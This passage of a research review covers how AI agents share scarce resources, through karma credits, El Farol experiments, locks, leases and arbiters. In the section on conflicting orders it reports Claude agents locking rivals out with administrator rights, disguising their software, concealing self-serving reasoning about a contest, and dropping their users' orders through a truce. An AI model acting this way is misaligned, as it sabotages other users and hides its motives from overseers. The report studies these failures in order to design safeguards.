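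- If there are also many auctions at once, so that any two agents rarely meet, no agent can gain much by switching to another strategy.

The proofs also assume that the value of winning varies independently from one auction to the next and never falls to zero, so they do not cover an agent that can tell today that it will be in a hurry tomorrow. The condition that any two agents rarely meet may hold for private cars in a large city, but not for three robotaxi companies that each direct hundreds of cars and meet one another all day.

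### How people used the credits

*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) tested karma on 400 people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They played 50 rounds in groups of 20. Each person started with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. In each round, the software paired players at random and gave each a private urgency. The higher bidder scored points equal to their urgency and gave up the credits they bid, which were split among the group. Players with higher scores earned more money.

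The game had four versions, which combined two urgency patterns with two bidding rules. Urgency was either 5 in half the rounds and 1 in the rest, or 9 in a quarter of the rounds and 1 in the rest. Players could either bid any amount up to their balance or choose only between nothing and half their balance.

In 19 of the 20 groups, the total score was higher than a coin toss would have produced on average. The median gain was 5 per cent in the groups with frequent, moderate urgency and 9 per cent in those with rare, high urgency. Always serving the more urgent player would have raised scores by about 33 and 50 per cent respectively, so the typical group achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain. Players' main mistake was bidding too much in non-urgent rounds. Those whose bids were, on average, within one credit of the equilibrium got nearly the full benefit.

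Training seems to help a lot. When 28 graduate students from a game theory class played one of the versions, their median gain was 37 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the online players. Limiting players to two possible bids did not significantly change the gains. Elokda and colleagues suggest that a person could decide only whether to compete and let a program set the amount.

They also report that 90 per cent of participants did better than under random allocation, but this does not mean that nine in ten people gained. They sorted the players into tenths by how much they gained, and compared each tenth with the corresponding tenth under a coin toss. Nine of the ten did better. In the second-lowest tenth, the median player still scored 13 per cent less than a coin toss would have given them on average. The lowest tenth did worse than its counterpart, and included most of the 23 people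 who dropped out, for whom the software bid zero. Among the players who stayed, the lowest tenth did about as well under karma as under a coin toss.

### Food banks and shared computers

American food banks have used similar credits since 2005 to divide donated food. They bid "shares" for the loads they want, and the winners pay what they bid, a rule the organisers preferred because it was simple and transparent. At the end of each day, the spent shares go back to the food banks. A food bank with plenty of pasta can save its shares for fresh fruit. Elokda and colleagues, citing a 2022 study by the economist Canice Prendergast, report that food banks participated more and that donations moved more freely.

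Food banks provide the best evidence that such credits can work for years outside a laboratory. But they are established charities that expect to keep taking part, and one food bank could not easily pose as several.

In a 2023 system for sharing computing capacity, also called Karma, users donate the part of their share they don't need, earn credits when others borrow it, and spend credits when they borrow. The operator can guarantee each user a fraction of their own share whenever they request it. *Credit Fairness* (2026) notes that nobody had formally analysed the version with this guarantee, and that it was still unclear whether that version fully protects against users who misstate their demand.

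### Hoarders, newcomers and fleets

In simulation, a tax on balances evened out the advantage of hoarding. Elokda and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, mixed equal numbers of short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Without the tax, the far-sighted ones bid slightly less, built up larger balances and went first somewhat more often. The tax took 0.005k² credits from a balance of k, which is half a credit from a balance of 10 and 2 credits from a balance of 20, and the proceeds were shared out equally. Another remedy is to cap balances, as the experiment with human players did.

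The short-sighted agents can also represent agents that expect to leave soon, so the tax helps those agents too. An agent on its last trip has no reason to keep credits and will bid its whole balance. The agent can spend only what it has, and the credits stay in the system, so the damage is small unless it can return under a new name with a fresh balance.

A newcomer that starts with no karma may have to wait even on an urgent trip, but a generous starting balance rewards owners who keep opening new accounts. The operator could issue the starting balance in instalments, though none of these karma studies tested that.

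Equal payouts also reward accounts that do nothing. If 100 cars pay 300 credits a day in total, each gets 3 back. If one owner adds 50 fake accounts, every account gets 2, and the owner collects 100 extra credits a day at the other drivers' expense. A car that switches between these accounts can then outbid honest drivers. A real car that rarely leaves the garage also accumulates credits, although its owner has not given way to anyone.

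Giving the credits to the loser avoids this, because an account then earns credits only when its car waits. But each fake account would still come with a starting balance. Linking each account to a vehicle registration would limit their number, as it would in auctions. None of the karma studies tested a defence against fake accounts.

A fleet has many real accounts, and pooling their credits can be useful. Its empty cars could give way all day and pass their credits to cars with passengers, which is the kind of exchange karma should encourage. But a large fleet could also save credits across a whole city and spend them in one district, where its cars would win almost every contest against a smaller rival. It might send empty cars into busy streets to earn credits by waiting, which would add to congestion. An operator could stop fleets from transferring credits between cars or cap what a fleet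 may spend in one area, but these measures are untested too.

The bidders in these studies were people or programs that followed computed strategies, not language-model agents. Zhou and colleagues did have language models bargain over road space, but those models had no credits to save. Some of them received aggressive instructions. Under karma, an agent with such instructions would spend its credits on trivial trips, as many of the human players did, and its principal would then have to wait when a trip was urgent.

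## Do language-model agents share well without a rule?

Queues, auctions and karma all need someone to set them up, but agents will also meet where nobody has. Researchers have tested whether capable language models can then work out a fair arrangement for themselves, and several of these tests use a puzzle that the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994.

### The El Farol problem

El Farol is a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. In Arthur's puzzle, an evening there is pleasant only if the bar is not too full, and people decide each week whether to go without knowing what the others will do. In the version for machines, N agents decide in every round whether to try for a resource of capacity C. If more than C try, the resource overloads; otherwise, all who try are served. A forecast that everyone believes turns out wrong, because if all the agents expect a quiet round, they all try.

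A simple strategy is for each agent to try with probability C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents, so that average demand equals capacity. With three agents and a capacity of one, each tries with probability 1/3. The probability that nobody tries is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the probability that exactly one agent tries is 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 12/27. The resource overloads in the remaining 7/27 of rounds, or 25.9 per cent. With four agents and a capacity of two, each tries with probability 1/2. The probability that exactly three try is 4/16 and the probability that all four try is 1/16, so the resource overloads in 5/16 of rounds, or 31.25 per cent.

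Independent coin tosses are a weak baseline, since agents that took turns would never overload the resource. Agents that reason alike can still do worse than this baseline. Suppose four agents see the same history and draw the same conclusion from it, so that a single coin toss in effect decides for all of them. Each agent still tries half the time, but all four try in the same rounds. The resource is overloaded in half the rounds and idle in the other half, and no agent is ever served.

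Most groups lie somewhere between these extremes. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the general formula. If each agent tries with probability p, and the choices of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of demand = N p (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) ρ].

The factor N − 1 means that a weak correlation does more damage in a large group. Suppose 100 agents share a resource with a capacity of 50, and each tries to use it with probability 0.4, so that average demand is 40. If they choose independently, the resource overloads in about 2 per cent of rounds. A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice between two agents, but here it makes the variance of demand about six times as large and raises the overload rate to roughly 20 per cent.

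### Do larger models overload the resource more?

Mori and Johnson had groups of three or four language-model agents play the game for 30 to 100 rounds. The agents knew N and C, saw the attendance in the last five to ten rounds, and were told to score as many points as possible. They could not communicate. Most also had a persona, such as an optimist or someone who avoids crowds. In 43 runs with 154 agents in total, the main comparison was between larger and smaller models in groups of four with a capacity of two. The table shows how often the resource overloaded, alongside calculated benchmarks.

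| | Three agents, capacity 1 | Four agents, capacity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take turns | 0% | 0% |
| Each agent tosses its own coin, with probability C/N | 25.9% | 31.25% |
| One toss decides for all, with probability C/N | 33.3% | 50% |
| Nash equilibrium under the experiment's scoring | 50% | 57% |
| Smaller language models | – | 53.8% |
| Larger language models | 25–89%, depending on persona | 72.5% |

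Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning made the agents act in step, but the larger models must also have requested the resource too often. They overloaded it in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Every overloaded round takes at least three requests, so if the four agents had made a combined average of two requests per round, they could have overloaded the resource in at most two thirds of rounds, however closely their choices matched.

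The scoring encouraged this. An agent gained a point by trying when there was room or by holding back when there was overload, and otherwise lost a point. So if two agents filled the resource exactly, the other two each lost a point for staying away, although there was no room for them. In the equilibrium where all four agents use the same probability, each tries about 65 per cent of the time, which overloads the resource in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models did slightly better than that. An operator has good reason to compare the agents with tosses at C/N, but the agents' instructions were to score points, not to prevent overload.

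The gap between larger and smaller models is also hard to interpret. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that N, C, the personas and the method of adding randomness all varied with model size, and they give no confidence intervals. Persona alone made a much bigger difference than the 19-point gap between model sizes. In groups of three larger models, the resource overloaded in 25 per cent of rounds when all the agents were cautious and in 89 per cent when all were optimists.

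Two of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. If the resource overloads in 72.5 per cent of rounds, the average agent must help cause the overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Yet the paper puts 19 of the 20 agents from its large-model runs with groups of four into a category whose average is 21 per cent.

The models are also old. The smaller ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the larger ones were GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each group mixes models released more than a year apart, so comparing the groups does not isolate the effect of model age either.

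An operator who watched only for overload would miss the agents that rarely tried to use the resource and went long stretches without it. About a quarter of the 154 agents fit this description, and their longest wait averaged 73.5 rounds. Three of them got nothing in 100 rounds. Another three agents tried in every round and also got nothing, because the resource was always overloaded.

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had earlier placed 20 agents around a simulated bar and let them talk. Those agents did not fully solve the problem either. According to Mori and Johnson, attendance hovered slightly above the limit.

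### Seven small models and a crossover

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson studied seven agents built on GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, language models with 124 to 410 million parameters. These models are tiny by current standards, but Johnson argues that a device without a reliable connection may have to run a model this small.

Each model received a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", recording how many agents had tried in recent rounds, and predicted the next digit. It did not read any rules or weigh any arguments. A separate program added the probabilities the model gave to the numbers from 0 to C. The agent then tried with a probability based on this sum, or on its opposite if it had a contrary disposition.

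Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. Each agent tosses a coin.
2. Identical agents also adjust their dispositions by trial and error.
3. The agents use different models, with fixed dispositions.
4. The agents use different models and adjust their dispositions.
5. A further program also groups agents with similar dispositions into "tribes".

When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, the coin tosses caused the least overload. Above that point, levels 4 and 5 caused the least, and their overload was close to zero. The difference was largest when the resource could serve only one agent. Level 5 then overloaded it in 91.5 per cent of rounds, whereas the coin tosses would have done so in 26 per cent.

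But Johnson built the coin-flipping agents at level 1 to try with probability C/N, which made their average demand equal to C. The agents at the other levels did not know C or N. The program that processed their forecasts used C, but nothing adjusted their average demand to match it. So the most successful agents under scarcity were the ones whose designer had already set their demand correctly. The comparison shows the value of knowing how scarce the resource is, but gives little evidence about whether intelligence does harm.

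The levels also don't differ in how capable the language models are. They add variety, learning and grouping, but every level that uses language models uses the same small size, and the first two levels are calculations with no language model. Johnson's evidence that more capable models do worse comes from the earlier comparison with Mori, in which personas and other settings varied along with model size.

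At least for level 5, the crossover near one half occurs because about three or four of the seven agents tried in a typical round, and this number did not rise towards C as capacity grew. That many agents overload a resource that serves two and leave part of a resource that serves six unused. With coin tosses at C/N, average demand rises with capacity. At a capacity of five, coin tosses still overload the resource in 36 per cent of rounds, but they also use more of it than the agents do, so near-zero overload partly reflects unused capacity.

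Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to give all the cars the same cheap software, and a city with five stations to invest in diverse models that learn. A city that knows how many cars and chargers it has could instead put the cars in a queue, which would not overload the chargers in either case.

### Copies that make the same choice

There is better evidence that copies of one model behave alike. In experiments Anthropic reported in August 2026, 30 agents started building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to create something impressive, more than half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could discuss their plans.

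Anthropic also had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. Without another way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job.

Agents don't have to be identical to produce such a flood, though Anthropic presents this one as a result of conformity. If asking more often improves an agent's chances and has no downside, any agent has a reason to do it. The trading bots that filled blockchains with speculative transactions had different owners and code. The run shows how bad the flooding became, but Anthropic does not say how many jobs the system could have accepted under a sensible rule, so we can't tell how much work the flooding prevented.

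*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measures the similarity more directly, in controlled experiments that asked people and 16 language models to name, for example, a city or a letter of the alphabet. When players were rewarded for matching, two copies of the same model matched 72 per cent of the time and two people 31 per cent. When players were rewarded for differing, the copies still matched 27 per cent of the time and people 3.5 per cent. In the second case, the models often explained correctly that they should pick something obscure, but two copies that follow this advice may well think of the same obscure city.

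### What newer models do

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran the closest test with recent models in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*. They told each agent that its group's goal was for one third of the members to participate, and that the members could not communicate. Each group had four members, but the agents did not know this. Unlike in El Farol, the agents all had the same interest and decided only once.

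The prompts also contained a long random identifier unrelated to the task. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and participated when it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each agent had its own identifier, this worked as well as separate coin tosses. When all four agents had the same identifier, 91 per cent of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88 per cent of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about 20 per cent expected from independent choices. On the researchers' measure of error, these groups did worse than if nobody had ever participated.

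A common type of database identifier caused a different failure. These identifiers begin with their creation time, so those created this year all fall near the bottom of the range. About 95 per cent of the agents participated, even though each had a different identifier.

Ezaki and colleagues define "reasoning alike" much more precisely. The same models shared well or badly depending on a line of the prompt that a system designer might overlook. Mixing suppliers may not help much, because GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models gave the same answer to the same code more than 90 per cent of the time. The smaller GPT-6 Luna depended less on the code, and only 33 per cent of its groups were unanimous when they shared a code.

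Some results are more encouraging. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a table of payoffs, told them that the other players were copies of the same model, and let them choose once without communicating. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always did better than the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. This was also true in games where the players had to choose differently, although several smaller open models came close to the worst possible result in those games.

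However, the researchers queried the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2, which may have helped the best models break the tie, and two cars that meet in a lane have no such numbers. In congestion games with four to six agents and two possible actions, most of the open models fell below the benchmark, but DeepSeek-R1 14B and a small Gemma 4 model did well. With three actions, those two also fell slightly below it. Gemini and GPT-5.6 were not tested in these larger groups because it would have cost too much, so the contrary evidence for the strongest models is limited to pairs.

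### Putting the coin outside the model

Telling agents to act randomly is not enough to make their choices differ. When Ezaki and colleagues added an instruction to participate with probability 1/3, independently of the others, 61 per cent of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 69 per cent of the Gemini groups with a shared code were still unanimous. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies differed more often when they first listed many answers and then picked one at random, or when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, but neither change made the copies differ as much as people do.

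Supplying the randomness from outside works much better. When Ezaki and colleagues put a separate random number in each agent's prompt, the agents participated exactly when their number was below 1/3, in all 768 cases. Mori and Johnson similarly propose that a language model set the probability and ordinary software make the random choice.

Ordinary software already makes random choices of this kind when it spaces out retries. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in language-model services, recommends random, growing delays, like those of early Ethernet, for agents that all lose their connection at once.

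But random access uses a resource poorly. In the case with four agents and a capacity of two, independent coin tosses serve an average of one agent per round if nobody is served during an overload, so half the capacity is wasted. Someone also has to know the capacity C and the number of agents N to choose the probability. AIMD, the rule by which Internet senders raise their rates slowly and cut them sharply, needs neither number because it adjusts to signs of congestion, but it suits continuous flows better than a single charging bay.

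### Telling agents about one another

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on good practice, and says its success would depend on the agents' instructions, motivations and willingness to collaborate. The report gives no result for a forum in the job-queue experiment. In another experiment, 45 agents with a forum learned to specialise as they searched software for security flaws. They found far more flaws than agents working separately, but used four times as many tokens and searched a wider area. Within the area the separate agents covered, the two methods were about equally efficient.

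A more structured proposal is the Ripple Effect Protocol, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the technology company Cisco. Chopra (2025), in *Levels of Agentic Coordination*, explains the motivation using concert tickets. Checking the site the moment sales open is a good plan for one agent, but if two million agents do it, the site crashes in what Chopra calls a "digital stampede".

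Under the protocol, each agent sends its neighbours its decision and a *sensitivity*, a statement of how the decision would change in other circumstances. For example, a wholesaler's agent might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10 per cent. Software or a language model combines the neighbours' statements into a few shared figures, such as a target stock level, which the agents consider when making their next decisions.

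*Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared its protocol with agents that exchanged only their decisions and reasons. In a simulated supply chain where customer demand suddenly doubled, the protocol cut total costs from $7,300 to $4,251. In a simulated fishery with 12 companies, it kept the fish stock above a critical level for two seasons longer, but the stock still collapsed. All the agents ran Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, with three to five trials per setting. The tests also relied on agents cooperating and reporting honestly, and the paper leaves protection against false reports to future work.

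They did not test the protocol on El Farol, and it may not fit that problem well. Suppose four identical agents compete for two places, and each reports that it would stay away if it expected three or more to try. Because the reports are identical, they give no agent more reason than the others to stay away. Chopra's ticket example has a similar weakness. An agent sees early signs that other groups are moving from Friday to Tuesday, so it suggests Tuesday too. If every agent does that, the rush moves to Tuesday.

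More information can even make congestion worse. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, another small, older model, in El Farol and five other games. Each agent at first saw only a summary of the last round, then more and more of the other agents' past choices. The added information tended to help, or did no harm, in games where the group gained by agreeing, but it tended to lower the group's total payoff in El Farol.

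The right amount of information probably depends on the task, since agents bidding for shares of a resource behaved erratically when they could see only the total of the bids. How strongly agents react to what they learn also matters. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) studies a game in which each member of a group picks a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. When the total was 30 too high, human groups typically lowered it by about 23, while groups of language models lowered it by about 42 and so kept overshooting the target.

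In large groups, almost a fifth of people also kept the same number for a whole game and let the others adjust, but no language model did. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be steadier. Even so, Maini and colleagues identify a useful way to divide the work, because a group is easier to coordinate when some of its members don't change their choice.

### Giving agents an order

These agents all need to do different things, but nothing tells them which of them should do what. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) states that identical agents without randomness provably miss the best outcome if they are truly decentralised. It also describes a remedy from earlier research that takes a single round of messages. Every agent broadcasts a random string, and if no two strings match, the agents can sort them and take turns in that order. This uses randomness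 only once, to set up the queue, so it wastes far less capacity than tossing coins in every round.

Without a rule, agents can sometimes work out who goes first from their surroundings. *Theory of Scene* (2026) has each agent work out a division of labour from the current situation, much as a right-of-way rule might require the car nearest to a passing place to reverse. But in its tests, identical agents that acted only on what they could all see chose the same target, and when five of them shared a common pool, none had a reason to limit what it took.

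Agents have even less to do under a fixed scheduler, because they do not have to reason about one another. In simulations by Agyemang and colleagues, the HiveMind scheduler prevented most or all of the failures among agents that shared a service, although the work took longer than in the uncoordinated runs, which ended quickly because the agents failed. No comparable test has compared a scheduler with recent models that each receive their own random number, but only the scheduler can fill every place.

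Johnson objects that small devices cannot keep contacting a central coordinator, since the connection may be slow, broken or under attack. That rules out a distant server, but agents that share a resource can often use a coordinator nearby. A charger can keep its own queue, and a wireless access point can assign time slots to the monitors and pumps in a hospital ward. The resource can then refuse an agent that tries to go out of turn, whereas an order that the agents agree among themselves works only while they all follow it. Either arrangement can fail if the agents have enough access to change the scheduler or sabotage one another.

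## What happens when agents have conflicting orders and neither yields?

When agents compete for capacity, a scheduler can settle the conflict because each agent still gets what it needs, only later. Vans that take turns at a charger all end up charged. But taking turns doesn't help when agents have orders to put the same object into different states. If one agent must keep a warehouse at 15 degrees and another must keep it at 20, each agent's setting will last only until the other's next turn.

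Agents with the same goal can also undo one another's work, but that is easier to fix than contradictory orders, because one agent can do the work for all of them. When Anthropic used parallel agents to build a compiler, they worked well as long as each could pick a different failing test. Once they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which is one large task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

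### Three languages for one program

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment with conflicting orders. Three copies of the same Claude model each had their own virtual machine, and a fourth machine ran a Python program. The researchers told one copy to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, none had information about the others. The experiment had 120 four-hour runs per model.

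Agents based on every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another out of the system and disguised their own software so that rivals would leave it alone.

Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome: one agent won by force, locking the others out; all but one agent gave up; all three agreed on a truce; or the conflict was still going on after four hours. With Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

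The 98 per cent figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because it counts only the final state. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, an agent first won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. This worked because a lockout is reversible, but a truce would have come too late if the agent had deleted a rival's only copy of its work. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can resort to force more quickly. But greater capability doesn't always mean less cooperation, since the two older models had the worst record of all.

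The truces also differed in quality. In many, the agents removed their hostile software, left notes explaining the conflict and asked for a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The Rust agent proposed such a contest expecting to win, and warned itself in its reasoning not to be seen choosing measures that would help it win. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned their orders.

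*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that two of the three users lost what they had asked for through an agreement they took no part in. Someone had to lose, because the program could not be in three languages, but the agents had no good reason to choose the language by performance. A user might want TypeScript because the company's staff can maintain it, even if Rust is faster.

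### What the administrator rights contributed

Each agent had administrator rights and could change the others' access. One Mythos Preview agent noted that it could use these rights to stop the others from installing their versions. It recognised that this might harm real colleagues, but weighed that risk against an endless conflict that would make the program unusable.

These rights made lockouts possible, and they would also have undermined any rule stored on the shared machine, since an agent could have deleted a lock or edited a log. But they did not cause the conflict, because agents permitted only to install their own versions could still have replaced one another's for four hours. With narrower rights, some of the conflicts that ended by force might therefore never have settled. Estimating how many would require runs in which agents lacked these rights.

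The researchers also chose the contradictory orders, and all the agents were Claude models. The results therefore show how such a conflict can develop, but not how often one would arise in ordinary use.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* recommends isolating agents from core systems, giving them only the access they need and checking logs regularly. In this case, each agent could have worked on its own copy, with only a release program outside the agents' control able to replace the live version. The agents could then have disagreed without damaging anything, but someone would still have had to tell the release program which version to install.

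### Locks for agents that think slowly

A lock lets only one agent change an object at a time. *Position* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) argues that many failures among language-model agents that look like poor communication are problems that database designers have studied for decades. In a *stale read*, agent A reads a file and writes code that uses one of its functions, while agent B renames the function. Both do their jobs correctly, but A's code no longer works. In a *lost update*, two agents copy the same file and change different parts, and whichever saves last erases the other's work.

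Language models make these problems worse because they can reason for minutes between reading something and acting on it. Suppose three agents each need five minutes to think before changing the same object. If each locks the object while it thinks, the third has to wait ten minutes. If an agent thinks without locking the object, another may change it in the meantime, and the agent that was thinking may have to start again. If others change it at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance of a change during those five minutes is 1 − e^(−5/10), or 39 per cent. Halving the thinking time lowers the chance to 22 per cent.

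Smaller locks can reduce both kinds of waste. If agents lock single functions instead of whole files, two agents can edit different functions in the same file at once, although the system has more locks to track. Agents can also work on separate copies and check for conflicts when they merge them. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which agents with separate copies scored 63.3 per cent on coding tasks, while agents in a shared workspace scored 55.5 per cent and a single agent scored 57.2 per cent.

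*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on ten pairs of conflicting tasks. In one pair, agent A had to repair three services running faulty software, and agent B had to make a test copy of one of them. Without coordination, A listed the services before B's copy existed, and B copied the service before A repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the fault. Giving each agent its own objects to change would not have prevented this, because A and B never changed the same one.

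| Method | Time | Copy free of the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Check at the end, and start again after a conflict | 63.7 s | Yes |
| Notify the affected agent, which repairs its work | 32.8 s | Yes |

The locks led to a deadlock because both agents began by reading widely, which gave each one locks that blocked the other's changes. The system had to cancel and restart B's work. Across all ten pairs, locks caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial and were only 4 per cent faster than running the agents in sequence. Checking at the end was 7 per cent slower than running them in sequence and used 83 per cent more tokens.

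The last method, Lyu and colleagues' own, fixes an order among the agents at the start but lets them work at the same time. When a change may affect something that another agent has already read, the system notifies that agent, which decides whether the change matters and corrects only the affected part. The system records in advance how to undo each action. Before taking an action that cannot be undone, such as making a payment or sending an email, an agent has to wait until every agent ahead of it in the order has finished. The method was 1.4 times as fast as running one agent after the other and used 15 per cent more tokens. In 5 of 100 trials, an agent misjudged a notification. With no coordination, only 13 per cent of trials ended correctly.

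These tests count a result as correct if the agents could have produced it by working one after the other. That standard works for the repair and the test copy, but it doesn't resolve the conflict over the three languages. Agents working in turn would translate the program into Rust, then Go, then TypeScript, and the user whose agent went last would get their way. Locks can keep the program intact through these translations without settling which language it should be in.

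### Leases and a record of who holds what

A lease is a lock that expires, so a crashed agent cannot hold it forever, but a slow agent may still be working when its lease runs out. Suppose agent A takes a ten-minute lease on a file but works for twelve minutes. By then, agent B may hold the next lease. If each lease has a higher number than the last, say 41 for A and 42 for B, the file store can reject A's late change because 41 is out of date. Ordinary software can renew the lease while the model is running, but it needs a limit on renewals, or an agent stuck in a loop will hold the file indefinitely.

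A public record of leases could also reveal conflicts before they escalate. Each entry would list the object, the agent, its principal, the intended change and the expiry time. In Anthropic's experiment, the other two agents could have learned from an entry reading "migration to Rust, ordered by user 1" that they faced a contradictory order rather than sabotage.

Agents also have to read such a record. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that placed a joint order for several users. Blocking an agent from ordering until it had read its messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task.

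### An arbiter that does not know every aim

When a record reveals a conflict, an *arbiter* (a person or a program) can settle it. The arbiter needs real authority. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, naming one agent chief executive in the prompt made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* attributes this to the chief executive's lack of power to cancel work or control budgets. In the tests by Paliskara and colleagues, however, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when agents shared a budget.

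An arbiter may also have to work without knowing everything the agents want, since rival companies won't reveal their costs. Poudel and colleagues designed their power-grid study for this situation. The cost agent and the reserve agent proposed power levels for each device without disclosing their objectives. In each round, each agent chose how far to move towards a compromise, and a tool then found the concession of that size that least harmed the agent's own goal.

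The test used a standard model of a distribution grid with 123 connection points, to which the researchers added two diesel generators, three solar plants and two batteries. Both agents ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For the evening hour under study, the cost agent proposed drawing 600 kilowatts from the generators and 337.5 from the batteries. The reserve agent proposed leaving the generators off and charging the batteries at 337.5 kilowatts. Averaging the two proposals would mean running the generators at 300 kilowatts and leaving the batteries idle.

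The fixed procedure gives more weight to an agent that makes concessions:

weight = distance of first proposal from latest average / distance of current proposal from latest average

Suppose the cost agent cuts its diesel request to 300 kilowatts but still wants full power from the batteries, while the reserve agent moves halfway towards the average on both. Their weights are now about 1.34 and 2, and the new average is 210 kilowatts of diesel and 34 from the batteries. The reserve agent saves fuel, and the cost agent gets some battery power, which matters more to it than diesel. If both had moved straight towards the average, the average would not have changed, however far each moved. The procedure therefore improves on the simple average only when an agent concedes more on one device than on another.

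Poudel and colleagues ran 20 trials of each method and scored the results from 0, the worst possible outcome for an agent, to 1, the best.

| Method | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct bargaining | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediating agent | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Simple average of first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Direct bargaining had the best combined score. Its results left almost no room to help one agent without hurting the other, but they varied widely between trials and often favoured one side. According to Poudel and colleagues, more structure made the results steadier and fairer but less efficient. However, the average scores don't show the gain in fairness, and the mediator barely helped the cost agent.

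The study covers only two agents and one hour. The cost agent was also told that it would "not be considered in the future" if there was no agreement within ten rounds, which gave it a strong reason to compromise. Power levels are also easy to split, but a program written half in Rust and half in Go would suit nobody, so an arbiter has to choose one language.

### When should an agent stop and call a person?

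Anthropic wants agents to make important decisions on their own but to stop and defer to a person when their orders are ambiguous. Training can push them too far in either direction. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents trained to resist exploitation by others may cling to their current goals, while agents trained to work as subordinates may give up their own task too readily in favor of a group's.

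As a simple test, an agent should ask for instructions if the expected loss from carrying on exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose an agent finds a contradictory order, and waiting an hour for an answer would cost €25 in delay and staff time. If carrying on has a two-thirds chance of wasting another €90 of computing, the expected loss is €60, so the agent should ask. If the chance is only 5 per cent, the expected loss is €4.50, so it should carry on. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance of breaking a service that customers depend on, at a cost of €2,000, the expected loss rises by €100 and it should ask.

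The agent has to estimate these chances itself, and in Anthropic's experiment the agents misjudged their rivals' motives from the start. That favours asking a person early, before a mistaken suspicion leads to retaliation. The main objections are that some decisions cannot wait and that too many calls can overwhelm the people who answer them. A grid operator cannot leave a battery's setting undecided for hours, which is why the fixed procedure has a default after ten rounds.

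An agent that asks for permission loses less time if it pauses only the disputed step. The Rust agent could have kept writing and testing its version in a separate copy while it waited for permission to replace the live program. This might have wasted some computing, but it would not have harmed the other users.

*The Agents Called a Truce* recommends that a system outside the agents halt them when it detects contradictory instructions or repeated overwriting, so that stopping does not depend only on the agents' judgement. For instance, the system could freeze a program after two agents have replaced each other's versions twice, and restore the last version that both users had accepted. The threshold would have to be set carefully, because cooperating agents also revise one another's work. A freeze also favours whoever benefits from delay, so an agent with orders to keep the Python program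 could trigger one on purpose.

The question has to go to someone with authority over the program, along with all three agents' orders. If each agent had asked its own user, it would probably have received the same order again. When the users belong to different companies, there may be no one with that authority, so the operator of the shared system has to name someone before the agents start work.

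## How well does an agent stand in for its user?

The three agents in conflict over one program each had a clear instruction. An agent competing for a road or a charger often has much less information about what its user needs, and a fair rule helps the user little if the agent makes the wrong claim.

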